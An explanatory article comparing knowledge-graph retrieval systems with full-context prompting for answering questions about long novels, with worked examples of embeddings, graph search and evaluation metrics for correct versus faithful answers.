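# Knowledge-graph retrieval versus full-context prompting for answering questions from long documents

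## What are the two ways to give a model a book, and what is a grounded answer?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its answer to a question about a novel can draw on what it learned in training and on the prompt, which is the text that a user or program sends it. Anyone who wants answers about a particular document, such as a contract or a novel, therefore has to put its text in the prompt. Full-context prompting includes the whole document along with the question. Retrieval includes only a selection, which a search program chooses for each question. In graph retrieval, the search uses a knowledge graph, a network of the people, things and events in the document and the relations between them.

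### Tokens and context windows

Language models process text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In English, 1,000 words make roughly 1,300 tokens, and companies that sell access to models charge by the token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. The model's own output also counts toward this limit, and for Anthropic's Claude models that includes both the answer and the reasoning that precedes it.

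An ordinary novel of 80,000 to 100,000 words is about 105,000 to 135,000 tokens long. Zhang and Marfurt (2026) used *The Phantom of the Opera* and *Robinson Crusoe* in *GroundedKG-RAG*, one of the few direct tests of a graph against the full book. By their count, these novels have about 90,000 and 120,000 words, or roughly 120,000 and 160,000 tokens. Other tests use longer books. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 103 novels for *SagaScale*, 77 of them English, and the English ones average more than 250,000 tokens, or around 190,000 words. They chose long books on purpose, so this average is a poor guide to the length of a typical novel.

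All 103 of those novels are shorter than a million tokens, which is about what the leading models of late 2026 can take. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on the firm's index of model ability, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), and so does Gemini 4 Neon (Free Press Journal, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, 2026). The software directory TrustList, on its page *GPT-6.2 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for the answer. A directory is a weak source, but OpenAI's documentation for the preceding model, *GPT-6 Astra*, has the same numbers.

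Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* estimates that a million tokens fill about 1,500 A4 pages in 12-point Arial. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or about 2,500 pages for a million tokens. The estimates differ because the first is based on about 500 words per page and the second on about 300, which is closer to a printed book.

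The size of the window also depends on the product. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, takes a million tokens when a program calls it directly, but Anthropic lists 500,000 for it in its chat application. Smaller windows were common until recently, and they rule out most long novels. At most 20 of the 103 books that Du and colleagues collected were short enough to fit in a window of 128,000 tokens. Even when a book fits, the model may not use it well, so tests are needed to find out how well a model handles a very long prompt.

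### Passage retrieval

The usual alternative to giving a model the full text is passage retrieval, the simplest form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Du and colleagues tested a typical version.

First, a program cuts the book into passages, which in this test are 512 tokens each. A novel of 250,000 tokens yields nearly 490 of them. Next, an embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. The model used here produces 1,024 numbers per passage. Embedding models are much smaller than the models that write answers, and their developers train them to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. All this happens once per book.

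When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers too, and the program measures how close that list is to each passage's list. The usual measure is cosine similarity. If q is the question's embedding and p a passage's, then

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

where q · p is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

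For example, if each embedding has two numbers, the question might be (3, 4) and three passages might be (4, 3), (5, 0) and (−4, 3). All four vectors have length 5, so the denominator is 25 each time. The first passage scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, the second 15/25 = 0.60 and the third (−12 + 12)/25 = 0. The program then takes the K passages with the highest scores, where the designer fixes K in advance. With K = 2, it takes the first and second passages.

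Finally, the program puts the question and the chosen passages into a prompt and sends it to the reader, the language model that writes the answer. Du and colleagues set K to 3, so their reader received about 1,500 tokens, well under 1% of the average English novel in the collection. Their prompt let the reader either answer or flag the question as unanswerable.

A passage's similarity to a question is a poor guide to whether it contains the answer. For example, the question might be what Robinson Crusoe's companion on the island is called. Crusoe, who narrates the book, names the man after the day on which he saved his life, but the sentence that says so contains neither "Crusoe" nor "companion". A much earlier passage, in which Crusoe laments at length that he has no companion, may well score higher even though it doesn't contain the answer. One remedy is agentic retrieval, in which the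 model reads the first results, writes a new query and searches again until it has enough information. Du and colleagues allowed up to eight searches per question, which still gives the model no more than about 12,000 tokens.

### Knowledge graphs

Passage retrieval treats a book as separate pieces, while a knowledge graph records the relations between the people, things and events in it. Each person, thing or event is a node, and each relation between two nodes is an edge. An edge with its two nodes is a triple, such as (Crusoe, names, Friday). Late in the novel, Friday discovers his father lying bound in a canoe, which adds the triple (Friday, son of, man in the canoe). The two scenes are many pages apart, but both triples share the node for Friday. A program that follows edges can therefore get from Crusoe to the man in the canoe in two steps, even if no single passage mentions both facts.

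Graphs of this kind get large quickly. Zhang and Marfurt's graph of *The Tale of Peter Rabbit* has about 300 nodes and 700 edges, and their graph of *Robinson Crusoe* has 33,000 nodes and 80,000 edges. The graph serves as an index. A search over it, often again by cosine similarity, selects the text to put in the prompt, so the reader model doesn't have to take in the whole graph.

Systems differ in what that text is. Zhang and Marfurt store every node and edge with the sentences it came from in the original document, and pass those sentences to the reader. Other systems pass on summaries of parts of the graph, written by a language model. This affects how far the answer can be trusted, because a summary can contain claims that are not in the book.

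### The four conditions

Experiments on this subject compare up to four conditions, and they differ in what the reader has to work with.

| Condition | What the reader receives besides the question | Where a wrong answer can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answering | At most the title of the book | Gaps and errors in what the model learned in training |
| Full-context prompting | The whole book | The reader overlooks or confuses things in a very long prompt |
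| Passage retrieval | The K passages most similar to the question | The search misses the evidence, or the reader misuses it |
| Graph retrieval | Text that a search over the graph selects | The graph is wrong, the search misses the evidence, or the reader misuses it |

Closed-book answering is a control in the experiments rather than a practical way to consult a document. It is needed because models have been trained on many famous books. Zhang and Marfurt assume that this is true of the out-of-copyright books they used, and possibly of the test questions and answers too. In their closed-book condition, they ask the model to answer from its memory of the named book, so its score doesn't depend on retrieval or a long prompt. Du and colleagues went further and removed every question that any of four strong models could answer without the book. This filter accounts for most of the reduction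 from 11,584 questions to 1,124.

Neither team ran all four conditions. Zhang and Marfurt compared closed-book answering, the full book and two graph systems, but did not test plain passage retrieval. Du and colleagues compared passage retrieval, agentic retrieval and the full book, with a closed-book check, but did not test a graph system. Such gaps are common, so much of the case for or against graphs rests on combining tests of graph retrieval against passage retrieval with tests of passage retrieval against the full text. These tests use different books, questions and models, so subtracting a score in one from a score in another would prove very little.

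### Correct answers and faithful answers

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although nothing supports it, but people who measure hallucination do not all measure the same thing. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, meaning the model's tendency to guess at factual questions when it lacks the answer. This rate measures general knowledge and does not show how often the same model would invent something with the relevant book in its prompt. Zhang and Marfurt use the word for content that is absent from the source document. Their meaning is the useful one for questions about a supplied text, and it requires distinguishing two qualities of an answer.

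A correct answer agrees with the reference answer, which the test makers chose as the right one. An answer is faithful if the supplied source supports every claim in it, whether or not the source is true. "Grounded" means much the same as "faithful", with more emphasis on being able to point to the supporting sentences.

If a model with no text in its prompt is asked to name Crusoe's companion and answers "Friday", the answer is correct but ungrounded, because no supplied text supports it. Suppose a tester then gives the model an altered edition in which Crusoe saves the man on a Thursday and names him Thursday. The faithful answer is now "Thursday". "Friday" would still be true of Defoe's novel, but it would be a hallucination in the document-based sense because it contradicts the supplied text.

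When the prompt contains the ordinary edition of *Robinson Crusoe*, "Friday" is both correct and faithful, and a reader cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model took the name from the text or from memory. That may not matter for a question about the novel, but it should for a question about a contract. If the model fills in what such contracts usually contain, its answer will be worded just as confidently when this contract is different.

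A faithful response can also be incorrect. If the search brings back only Crusoe's lament about having no companion, the faithful response is to say that the supplied text does not contain the name. The test will mark this response wrong, even though the search caused the error. Evidence coverage measures the search separately, as the share of questions for which all the needed evidence reaches the reader. For full-context prompting, coverage is 100% whenever the book fits into the window and contains the answer.

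### How the choice arose

Patrick Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, introduced retrieval-augmented generation in 2020. Language models could then take in a few pages of text at most, so retrieval was the practical way to answer questions from a long document. In May 2023 Anthropic gave its Claude model a context window of 100,000 tokens, enough for a short novel such as *The Great Gatsby*. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of up to a million tokens, enough for all but the very longest novels. That April researchers at Microsoft published GraphRAG, which uses a language model to build a graph from a collection of documents and summarise parts of the graph.

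Giving the model the full book avoids the risk that a search will miss the evidence. It also saves the user from building an index, and it suits questions whose answer depends on many scenes rather than a single passage.

Supporters of graph retrieval argue that most of a book is irrelevant to most questions, so giving the model a few dozen well-chosen sentences costs less and is less likely to confuse it. The graph can also bring together facts from distant chapters. If it keeps its source sentences, a person can check the answer against them in a minute or two.

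## How does a book become a graph of linked sentences, and how does a question find them?

Zhang and Marfurt's GroundedKG-RAG uses small specialised programs to turn the book into a graph, and uses a large language model only at the end, to answer the question. Most other graph systems use a large language model to build the graph from the book's text.

### Sentences and pronouns

The program cuts the book into pieces of up to 5,000 tokens, following paragraph boundaries, and then cuts each piece into sentences.

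Many sentences in a novel make little sense alone because they refer to people and things by pronoun. Near the end of *The Tale of Peter Rabbit*, for example, Peter's mother puts him to bed, makes camomile tea and gives him "a dose of it". A search for tea would have trouble matching "it". The next step is coreference resolution, which works out which words refer to the same person or thing and replaces the vague ones. In this sentence, "Peter's mother" replaces "his mother" and "she", "Peter" replaces "him", and "some camomile tea" replaces "it". The program stores the rewritten sentence along with the original and its number.

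### Two ways to parse a sentence

A parser then works out who does what in each rewritten sentence. Zhang and Marfurt tried two kinds.

Semantic role labelling (SRL) finds each verb and labels the phrases around it by the role they play. The labels come from PropBank, a catalogue of English verb meanings. A0 is usually the one who acts and A1 the thing acted on, while A2 depends on the verb and is often a recipient or a destination. Other labels mark time and place. SRL keeps the original wording of each phrase.

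Abstract meaning representation (AMR) turns a whole sentence into one small graph of concepts and drops differences of wording. A verb becomes a numbered PropBank meaning, such as put-01. A noun phrase becomes its core concept, so "some camomile tea" becomes "tea", with "camomile" and "some" attached as modifiers. If the sentence mentions Peter three times, the graph has a single node for him.

The two parsers give the following results for the tea sentence.

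| Part of the sentence | SRL | AMR |
|---|---|---|
| Putting Peter to bed | put: A0 "Peter's mother", A1 "Peter", A2 "to bed" | put-01: A0 mother, A1 Peter, A2 bed |
| Making the tea | made: A0 "Peter's mother", A1 "some camomile tea" | make-01: A0 mother, A1 tea |
| Giving him the tea | gave: A0 "Peter's mother", A1 "a dose of some camomile tea", A2 "to Peter" | dose-01: A0 mother, A1 Peter, A2 tea |

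In their prose explanation of the example, Zhang and Marfurt label the last AMR action give-01, with the tea as A1 and Peter as A2. The parser output they print, which the table follows, has dose-01 instead, with Peter as A1 and the tea as A2, because the mother doses Peter with tea. The meaning is the same, but a question that uses the verb "give" has to match a node called "dose".

### Nodes, edges and their source sentences

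Each verb becomes an action node, and each thing that takes part in the action becomes an entity node. The SRL column has six different entity phrases, because "Peter" and "to Peter" count separately, as do the two phrases for the tea. The AMR column has four entities: the mother, Peter, the bed and the tea. With fewer duplicates, a question about tea leads to a single node.

A node is a small record that contains a label, the phrases the book uses for it, its type (entity or action) and a list of its source sentences. For example, the tea node has the label "tea", phrases such as "camomile tea" and "a dose of camomile tea", and a pointer to the bedtime sentence.

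Edges are records too, each with its own list of source sentences. A role edge connects an action to a participant, such as "make" to "tea" with the role A1. A time edge, labeled "next", connects an action to the one that follows it, such as "make" to "give" (or "dose"). The program adds time edges only between actions in the same sentence, so no time edge records that Peter's bedtime comes after his escape from Mr McGregor's garden.

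A node can connect distant parts of the book because it can have many source sentences. Zhang and Marfurt's examples include nodes named "eat_26" and "eat_27", which suggests that each occurrence of a verb gets its own node, while the node for an entity such as Peter is linked to sentences throughout the tale.

### Turning nodes into numbers

To make the graph searchable, the program gives every node an embedding. The basic version combines the node's name with the phrases that the book uses for it:

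Embed(v) = α · f(name) + (1 − α) · [f(text₁) + … + f(textₚ)] / p

Here f is a pretrained embedding model, text₁ to textₚ are the p phrases of node v, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the name. The program then scales the result to length 1.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, α is 0.5, and f gives (1, 0) for "tea", (0.8, 0.6) for "camomile tea" and (0.6, 0.8) for "a dose of camomile tea". The two phrases average to (0.7, 0.7). Half of (1, 0) plus half of (0.7, 0.7) is (0.85, 0.35), which has a length of about 0.92. Dividing by that length gives the tea node's embedding, about (0.92, 0.38).

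This embedding contains nothing about the node's place in the graph. Zhang and Marfurt also tried two variants that do include it. One mixes in the plain average of the node's q neighbours v₁ to v_q:

NeighborEmbed(v) = β · Embed(v) + (1 − β) · [Embed(v₁) + … + Embed(v_q)] / q

With β = 0.8, for example, the node's own embedding makes up 80% of the mixture. In principle, the mixture could separate the tea that Peter's mother makes from tea in another scene, since the two would have different neighbours.

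The other variant gives more weight to the neighbours that are most similar to the node:

AttentionEmbed(v) = β · Embed(v) + (1 − β) · [a₁ · Embed(v₁) + … + a_q · Embed(v_q)]

aⱼ = exp(Embed(v) · Embed(vⱼ)) / [exp(Embed(v) · Embed(v₁)) + … + exp(Embed(v) · Embed(v_q))]

The weights a₁ to a_q add up to 1. If a node has two neighbours, and its products with them are 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are about 0.69 and 0.31 instead of 0.5 each. All the vectors have length 1, so the products lie between −1 and 1, and no neighbour can have more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another.

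### From the question to the sentences

The program parses and embeds the question the same way it did the book, producing a small graph. For each node in the question's graph, it finds the 10 nodes in the book's graph with the highest cosine similarity. It collects the source sentences of all these nodes, removes duplicates and gives the rest to the reader along with the question.

The following toy example takes the 2 nearest nodes instead of 10 and uses invented similarities, except that the 0.92 for "tea" is the cosine between (1, 0) and the embedding calculated above. The book has four sentences:

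1. Peter's mother puts him to bed, makes tea and gives him a dose.
2. Mr McGregor hangs up the jacket and shoes as a scarecrow.
3. Peter's sisters have bread, milk and blackberries for supper.
4. Peter loses a shoe among the cabbages.

The question is "Who made the tea?", and its parse contains the nodes "make" and "tea".

| Node in the book's graph | Source sentence | Similarity to "make" | Similarity to "tea" |
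|---|---|---|---|
| make | 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| hang up | 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| tea | 1 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| supper | 3 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| cabbage | 4 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The two nodes nearest to "make" are "make" and "hang up", which lead to sentences 1 and 2. The two nearest to "tea" are "tea" and "supper", which lead to sentences 1 and 3. The reader therefore receives sentences 1, 2 and 3, and sentence 1 contains the answer.

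Sentences 2 and 3 are noise, and Zhang and Marfurt tried two filters to remove such sentences. One compares each selected sentence with the whole question and drops those below a similarity threshold. The other counts how many matched nodes point to each sentence and drops those below a minimum. In the toy example, two matched nodes point to sentence 1, but only one points to sentence 2 and one to sentence 3, so a minimum of two would leave only the sentence with the answer. On real questions, neither filter raised the scores, because both sometimes removed the needed sentence.

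In one of the paper's examples, the question is what Peter has for dinner after getting back home, and its parse has six nodes. The matches for "for dinner" include "for supper" and two "eat" nodes, which share no content words with it. The search selects 36 sentences, a large part of so short a tale, including a mention of the camomile tea. It deliberately retrieves many nodes, 10 per concept. Zhang and Marfurt point out that "Peter" matches "Peter" and "Peter's sister" before it matches "Peter's jacket", though the jacket may be what the question is about.

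The paper prints the tea sentence with "some camomile tea" where the book has "it", but leaves "his mother" unchanged, so the reader may be getting partly rewritten sentences. This does no harm here, but if coreference resolution substituted the wrong person, the reader couldn't tell the mistake from the book's own words.

### An index from concepts to sentences

The best-scoring setting uses AMR, the basic embedding, 10 matches per question node and no filter. It follows no edges and uses no information about neighbours, so deleting every edge from the finished graph would not change which sentences the search returns. In Zhang and Marfurt's formulas, the graph's structure affects the search only through the two neighbour embeddings, which this setting leaves out, although they write in their introduction that the search uses the structure to find related nodes.

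In this setting, the graph works as an index from concepts to sentences, like the one at the back of a book, but it can also match words with similar meanings. Passage retrieval compares the whole question with each passage, whereas the graph is searched separately for each concept in the question. The reader also gets single sentences, which are shorter than passages but come without the sentences around them. Parsing determines the entries in the index, and AMR helps by gathering the mentions of tea under one entry.

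The usual argument for graphs is that a program can follow edges from Crusoe to Friday and from Friday to his father. But GroundedKG-RAG's best setting never follows edges this way, so it can find the scene with the father only if some word in the question leads there directly.

### Systems that write their own text about the book

GraphRAG relies much more on a large language model. In *From Local to Global*, Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) have the model go through the text passage by passage, list the important entities and the relations between them, and write a short description of each. In their example, a news item reports that shares in NeoChip, an invented chip maker that a firm called Quantum Systems acquired in 2016, have just begun trading. The model should extract the two companies as entities, and a relation stating that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip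 became publicly traded.

It is a reasonable guess that the ownership ended then, but this is not stated in the news item, and a parent company can keep its shares when a subsidiary goes public. The guess nevertheless becomes part of the index. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of extraction is a form of summarising and that the resulting relations may not be explicit in the text.

The program then merges entities. Edge and colleagues merge those whose names match exactly. According to *Indexing Dataflow*, Microsoft's documentation for the software, entities must have the same name and type to be merged, and the model condenses all their descriptions into one. For a main character in a novel, the model might condense hundreds of descriptions, from every stage of the story, into one short text.

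Next, the Leiden algorithm divides the graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest. It then divides each community again until none can be divided further. At every level, each node belongs to exactly one community. The language model writes a report on each community, starting from the best-connected nodes and adding material until the prompt is full. When the detailed descriptions for a larger community don't fit, reports on the smaller communities inside it replace them as needed.

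GraphRAG is mainly used for questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are, and it answers them without a search. The program shuffles all the reports of one level and divides them into batches. From each batch, the model writes a partial answer and scores it from 0 to 100 for how helpful it is. The program discards answers with a score of 0 and adds the others to a final prompt, highest score first, until it is full. The final prompt therefore contains none of the original text. Four layers of generated text separate the original text from the final answer: the descriptions, the merged descriptions, the reports and the partial answers.

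The software also has a "local search" for questions about particular people or things. In this mode, the reader receives community reports, entities, relations and passages of the original text, in that order, according to *How Microsoft GraphRAG Works Step by Step (Part 2/2)*, a guide by the media company Bertelsmann. Mintlify's documentation page *Local search* shows that users can set how much of the prompt goes to passages and how much to reports. A system called "GraphRAG" may therefore show the reader some of the book's text or none of it, depending on the mode.

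A fixed template can produce a community report without a language model. *Dissecting GraphRAG* (Nishida, Munne et al., 2026) compared template reports with model-written ones. The template names the community after its three best-connected entities, lists every entity with a definition from an outside dictionary, and then lists every triple. The result reads badly, but it leaves nothing out and adds no claims of its own, so any error must come from the triples or the dictionary.

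*LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) also has a language model extract entities and relations, but it does not group them into communities. For each entity and relation, the model writes a paragraph summarising the relevant parts of the text. An entity's search key is its name. A relation can have several keys, including broad themes, so one between honey bees and industrial farming might also come up under "agriculture".

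When given a question, the model produces two lists of keywords. LightRAG matches the specific ones, such as the title of a novel, against entities and the general ones against relations. It then adds the immediate neighbours of whatever it finds, so it does follow edges, but only one step. The reader receives names, the written paragraphs and excerpts from the original text.

RAPTOR, which Parth Sarthi and colleagues published in 2024, uses a tree as its index and has no entities. The leaves are short pieces of the original text, about 100 tokens each in Zhang and Marfurt's description. The program groups pieces with similar embeddings, and a language model summarises each group. The process repeats with the summaries to build each higher level of the tree. A search can return pieces from any level, so the reader may get original text, summaries or both.

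### Walking the graph with PageRank

HippoRAG 2, introduced in *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025), builds its graph with a language model. It uses the graph's edges to search for passages, then gives the reader model only their original text.

The model extracts triples from each passage, and the subjects and objects of these triples become phrase nodes. A synonym edge connects each pair of phrases with a similarity above 0.8. Each passage is also a node, with an edge to every phrase extracted from it. For ten long documents from NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about books and film scripts, the graph has 9,224 phrase nodes and 4,111 passage nodes. More than half of its 132,097 edges are synonym edges. Zhang and Marfurt's graph of *Robinson Crusoe* alone has more than twice as many nodes, which suggests how much finer a sentence-by-sentence parse is.

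When a question arrives, an embedding model compares it with all the triples and selects the five closest. A language model then discards the irrelevant ones. Up to five phrases from the remaining triples become starting points for a walk through the graph. Every passage is also a starting point, weighted by 0.05 times its similarity to the question. If no triples remain, the program uses ordinary passage retrieval instead.

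The walk is a version of PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. A walker moves through the graph at random. At each step it follows one of the edges from its current node with probability d, and otherwise jumps back to one of the starting points. The score of a node is the share of time that the walker spends there in the long run. In the ordinary version the walker can jump to any node with equal chance, whereas personalized PageRank favours the nodes that matter for the question. The scores satisfy

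p = d · M · p + (1 − d) · s

where p is the list of scores, s is the list of starting weights, scaled to add up to 1, and M contains the probabilities of moving from one node to another. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues set d to 0.5.

One of their test questions asks which county Erik Hort's birthplace is in. The passage about Hort, an American soccer player, gives his birthplace as Montebello, New York, and only the passage about Montebello names the county. A three-node version of the graph has the phrase "Erik Hort", the phrase "Montebello" and the Montebello passage, in a chain. If Hort is the only starting point, the equations are

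- p(Hort) = 0.5 · ½ · p(Montebello) + 0.5
- p(Montebello) = 0.5 · [p(Hort) + p(passage)]
- p(passage) = 0.5 · ½ · p(Montebello)

The ½ is there because Montebello has two edges and the walker takes each half the time. The solution is 7/12 (about 0.58) for Hort, 1/3 (about 0.33) for Montebello and 1/12 (about 0.08) for the passage. The passage gets a score even though it started with no weight, because the walker can reach it in two steps.

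In the real run, "Montebello" is itself a starting point, because it appears in the triple (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello). Its weight is 1.0, against 0.05 for the best passage. Plain passage retrieval ranks the passages on Erik Hort, Horton Park and Hertfordshire highest, apparently because the names look alike. HippoRAG 2's walk moves the Montebello passage, which has the missing evidence, up to third place, but the irrelevant Horton Park passage stays second.

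The table sorts the systems so far by what the reader gets to see.

| System | What the reader receives | Does the search follow edges? |
|---|---|---|
| GroundedKG-RAG, best setting | Source sentences, possibly with pronouns replaced | No |
| HippoRAG 2 | Original passages | Yes, by a random walk |
| RAPTOR | Original passages and generated summaries | No, in a search across all levels |
| LightRAG | Generated descriptions and original excerpts | Yes, one step |
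| GraphRAG, local search | Generated reports and descriptions, and original passages | Yes, from entities to their relations |
| GraphRAG, whole-collection questions | Generated partial answers only | No |
| GraphRAG with template reports | Triples and dictionary definitions | No, the edges only form the communities |

The middle column matters most to someone who wants a faithful answer, because an answer can match generated text in the prompt and still be unfaithful to the book. Where the reader gets both kinds of text, it also matters which kind the answer relied on, and knowing the design is not enough to tell.

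### Recording when something is true

All the graphs described so far have trouble representing change. Characters in a novel fall out, marry, move away or are revealed to be someone else, but a triple such as (Snape, jinxes, Harry's broom) doesn't record when something happened. *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its examples from the first Harry Potter novel. Hermione Granger is strict about rules early on, but after an incident with a troll she helps her friends break them. A graph that merges all mentions of her into one node mixes her earlier and later behavior, and the earlier behavior may well dominate.

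E2RAG keeps mentions of a character separate. Hermione gets a new node for each passage in which she appears, with a description that fits that passage. Events also have nodes, which record a short description and the event's position in the book. The program links a mention to an event if both come from the same passage and the event's description includes the character's name. Repeated mentions of one event, however, merge into a single node that lists every place the event comes up.

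The language model also links events to each other with labels such as "precedes", "causes", "counteracts" and "reveals". These links are meant for questions such as who was jinxing Harry's broom at his first Quidditch match. The early chapters suggest it was Snape, and the reader learns much later that it was Quirrell and that Snape was trying to stop him. If the search finds the match, it can follow a "reveals" edge to the later scene.

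The model adds such an edge only when a single passage states or implies the connection. The link across the book therefore depends on the later passage mentioning the broom, and on the program recognising this as the event from many chapters before. An event's position in the book does not create any edges.

At question time, the model picks out phrases for people and events, and the program looks for matching nodes. From each matching event, the program goes one step further to the characters who take part and to linked events, and gives them part of that event's score. In some versions, the model guesses an answer before the search, and the program uses the guess to find better matches. A wrong guess can still help if it mentions the right people. The reader then receives the original passages, a written-out list of the nodes and edges, and the generated descriptions, so E2RAG combines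 all the kinds of text in the table above.

Lin (2026), in *NS-ST-GraphRAG*, attaches time to the relations instead. The test case is *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classical Chinese novel with 120 chapters and about 400 named characters. Every relation has a chapter number and an interval in story time, and entities also have places. Chapter numbers alone are too coarse, because one chapter may cover several days, and a major event such as the Imperial Consort's visit runs from chapter 17 into chapter 18. The intervals refer to well-known events whose order is clear from the text. For a question about the time before or after such an event, the program selects the part of the graph that was valid then and answers from its triples and their supporting text.

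The design also has fixed rules to catch impossible relations, such as a character who is his own ancestor. When a triple breaks a rule, the language model is supposed to extract it again, up to a set number of times. If the triple still breaks a rule after that, the program excludes it.

Lin has built only part of this. In the existing version, each event has a chapter and a position in the sequence, but relations do not yet have start and end points. The index of places and the repair by the language model are also missing, and triples that break a rule stay in the graph. A human expert confirmed twelve events as reference points. For a question about what happened "after" one of these events, the program searches from that event's chapter onwards, and for "before", it searches up to that chapter. The program would therefore treat a flashback in a late chapter as late, even though it describes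 something early.

Even this simple version can help. One development question asks who requested a divination from the nun Miaoyu after the jade was lost. The search finds the right passage with the time restriction, but without it the system answers from an unrelated earlier scene. In the version that Lin went on to test, the program uses the supporting text of each relation to locate about twenty places in the novel. The reader then gets the original text around those places, roughly 12,000 characters or 7,000 tokens in all, rather than bare triples.

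## How can one tell whether an answer is faithful to the book?

Most published scores measure whether an answer is correct, which is easier to check than whether it is faithful. Suppose a tester gives a system *The Tale of Peter Rabbit* and asks what Peter's mother gives him at bedtime. The reference answer is "camomile tea". The system answers "His mother gives him camomile tea with honey" and quotes the book's sentence about the tea as evidence, but the book doesn't mention honey.

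| Measure | What it checks | Result for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, usual version | Is the answer identical to the reference answer? | Fail |
| Exact match, looser version | Does the answer contain the reference answer? | Pass |
| ROUGE-L | How many words do the two share in the same order? | 0.40 out of 1 |
| BERTScore | How similar in meaning are their words? | About 0.75 out of 1, with invented similarities |
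| Model as judge | Does a language model consider the answer correct? | Probably a pass |
| Claim-by-claim support | What share of the answer's claims does the book support? | 1 of 2 |
| Verbatim citation | Does the quotation appear in the book word for word? | Pass |
| Joint score | Is the answer right, and does it cite the right lines? | Pass |

Only the claim-by-claim check identifies the honey as unfaithful to the book. The usual exact-match test also marks the answer wrong, but it would do the same to "His mother gives him camomile tea", which is faithful.

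### Comparing the answer with a reference answer

The usual exact match ignores differences in capitals and spacing and checks whether the answer is identical to the reference answer. Zhang and Marfurt use a looser version, in which the answer only has to contain the reference answer. This is fairer to models that answer in whole sentences, but it would also accept "either camomile tea or blackberries" when the reference is only one of the two. Their "sequence match" is looser still and accepts "his shoes and his jacket" when the reference is "his shoes and jacket".

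ROUGE-L gives partial credit based on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

P = length of LCS / number of words in the answer

R = length of LCS / number of words in the reference answer

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

P is called precision and R recall. The last formula, known as F1, is high only when both are high. In the honey example, the LCS is "camomile tea". The answer has eight words and the reference two, so P is 2/8, R is 2/2 and the score is 0.40. The wrong answer "peppermint tea" would score higher, at 0.50, because it is short and has one of the two words right. "Chamomile tea", which uses the other common spelling, would also score 0.50.

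Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compare meanings instead of spellings. They give each token an embedding that depends on the words around it, and match it to the most similar token in the other text. If r₁ to r_m are the embeddings of the reference's tokens and a₁ to a_n those of the answer's, all of length 1, then

R = (1/m) · Σᵢ maxⱼ (rᵢ · aⱼ)

P = (1/n) · Σⱼ maxᵢ (rᵢ · aⱼ)

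and the final score is again F1. Suppose that each word is one token, and that "camomile" and "tea" match their counterparts at 0.95, "honey" finds a best match of 0.60, and the other five words of the answer find 0.50 each. R is then 0.95, P is 5.0/8 = 0.625 and the score is about 0.75. "Peppermint tea" might get 0.90, because peppermint and camomile are both herbs that people make into tea. For this question, the difference between them is all that matters.

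Raw BERTScores are also hard to interpret, because they fall in a narrow range and even unrelated sentences score well above zero. The paper rescales them as (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score for random pairs of sentences. This spreads the scores out but doesn't change which system ranks first.

None of these measures uses the book, so they depend on the quality of the reference answers. In NarrativeQA, which Zhang and Marfurt use, people wrote the questions and answers from summaries. Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025), in *LiteraryQA*, found that 8 of the 177 books in NarrativeQA's test set had the wrong summary, which makes their questions unanswerable. After removing these books, along with plays and non-narrative texts, they had a language model correct the remaining questions and answers. It changed 1,608 of 4,223, although many of the changes were small rewordings.

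Two good human answers can differ in wording. *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (2017), which introduced the collection, estimates human performance by scoring the second reference answer to each question against the first, so differences in wording lower the human score.

Bonomo and colleagues also tested whether the measures ranked systems correctly. Seven models answered 500 questions from the original collection and 500 from the corrected one, and two of the researchers rated every answer from 1 to 5. The team used Kendall's tau to compare each measure's ranking of the models with the human ranking. Tau is 1 if the two rankings are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

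| Measure | Tau on NarrativeQA | Tau on the corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| METEOR, which also matches word stems and synonyms | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Three model judges, given the reference answers | 0.22 to 0.35 | 0.33 to 0.45 |
| The same judges, also given a summary of the book | 0.32 to 0.58 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

These numbers are very uncertain because they come from only seven models. The 95% interval for ROUGE-L on NarrativeQA runs from −0.48 to 0.42. ROUGE-L could still be moderately useful, but the experiment gives no reason to trust small differences in it.

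On the corrected questions, though, a model called NExtLong-8B had the highest ROUGE-L of the seven (0.42) but the lowest rating from Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the second-lowest ROUGE-L (0.25) and the highest rating. A likely reason is that the reference answers average about four tokens, so a model that answers in full sentences loses precision, as in the honey example.

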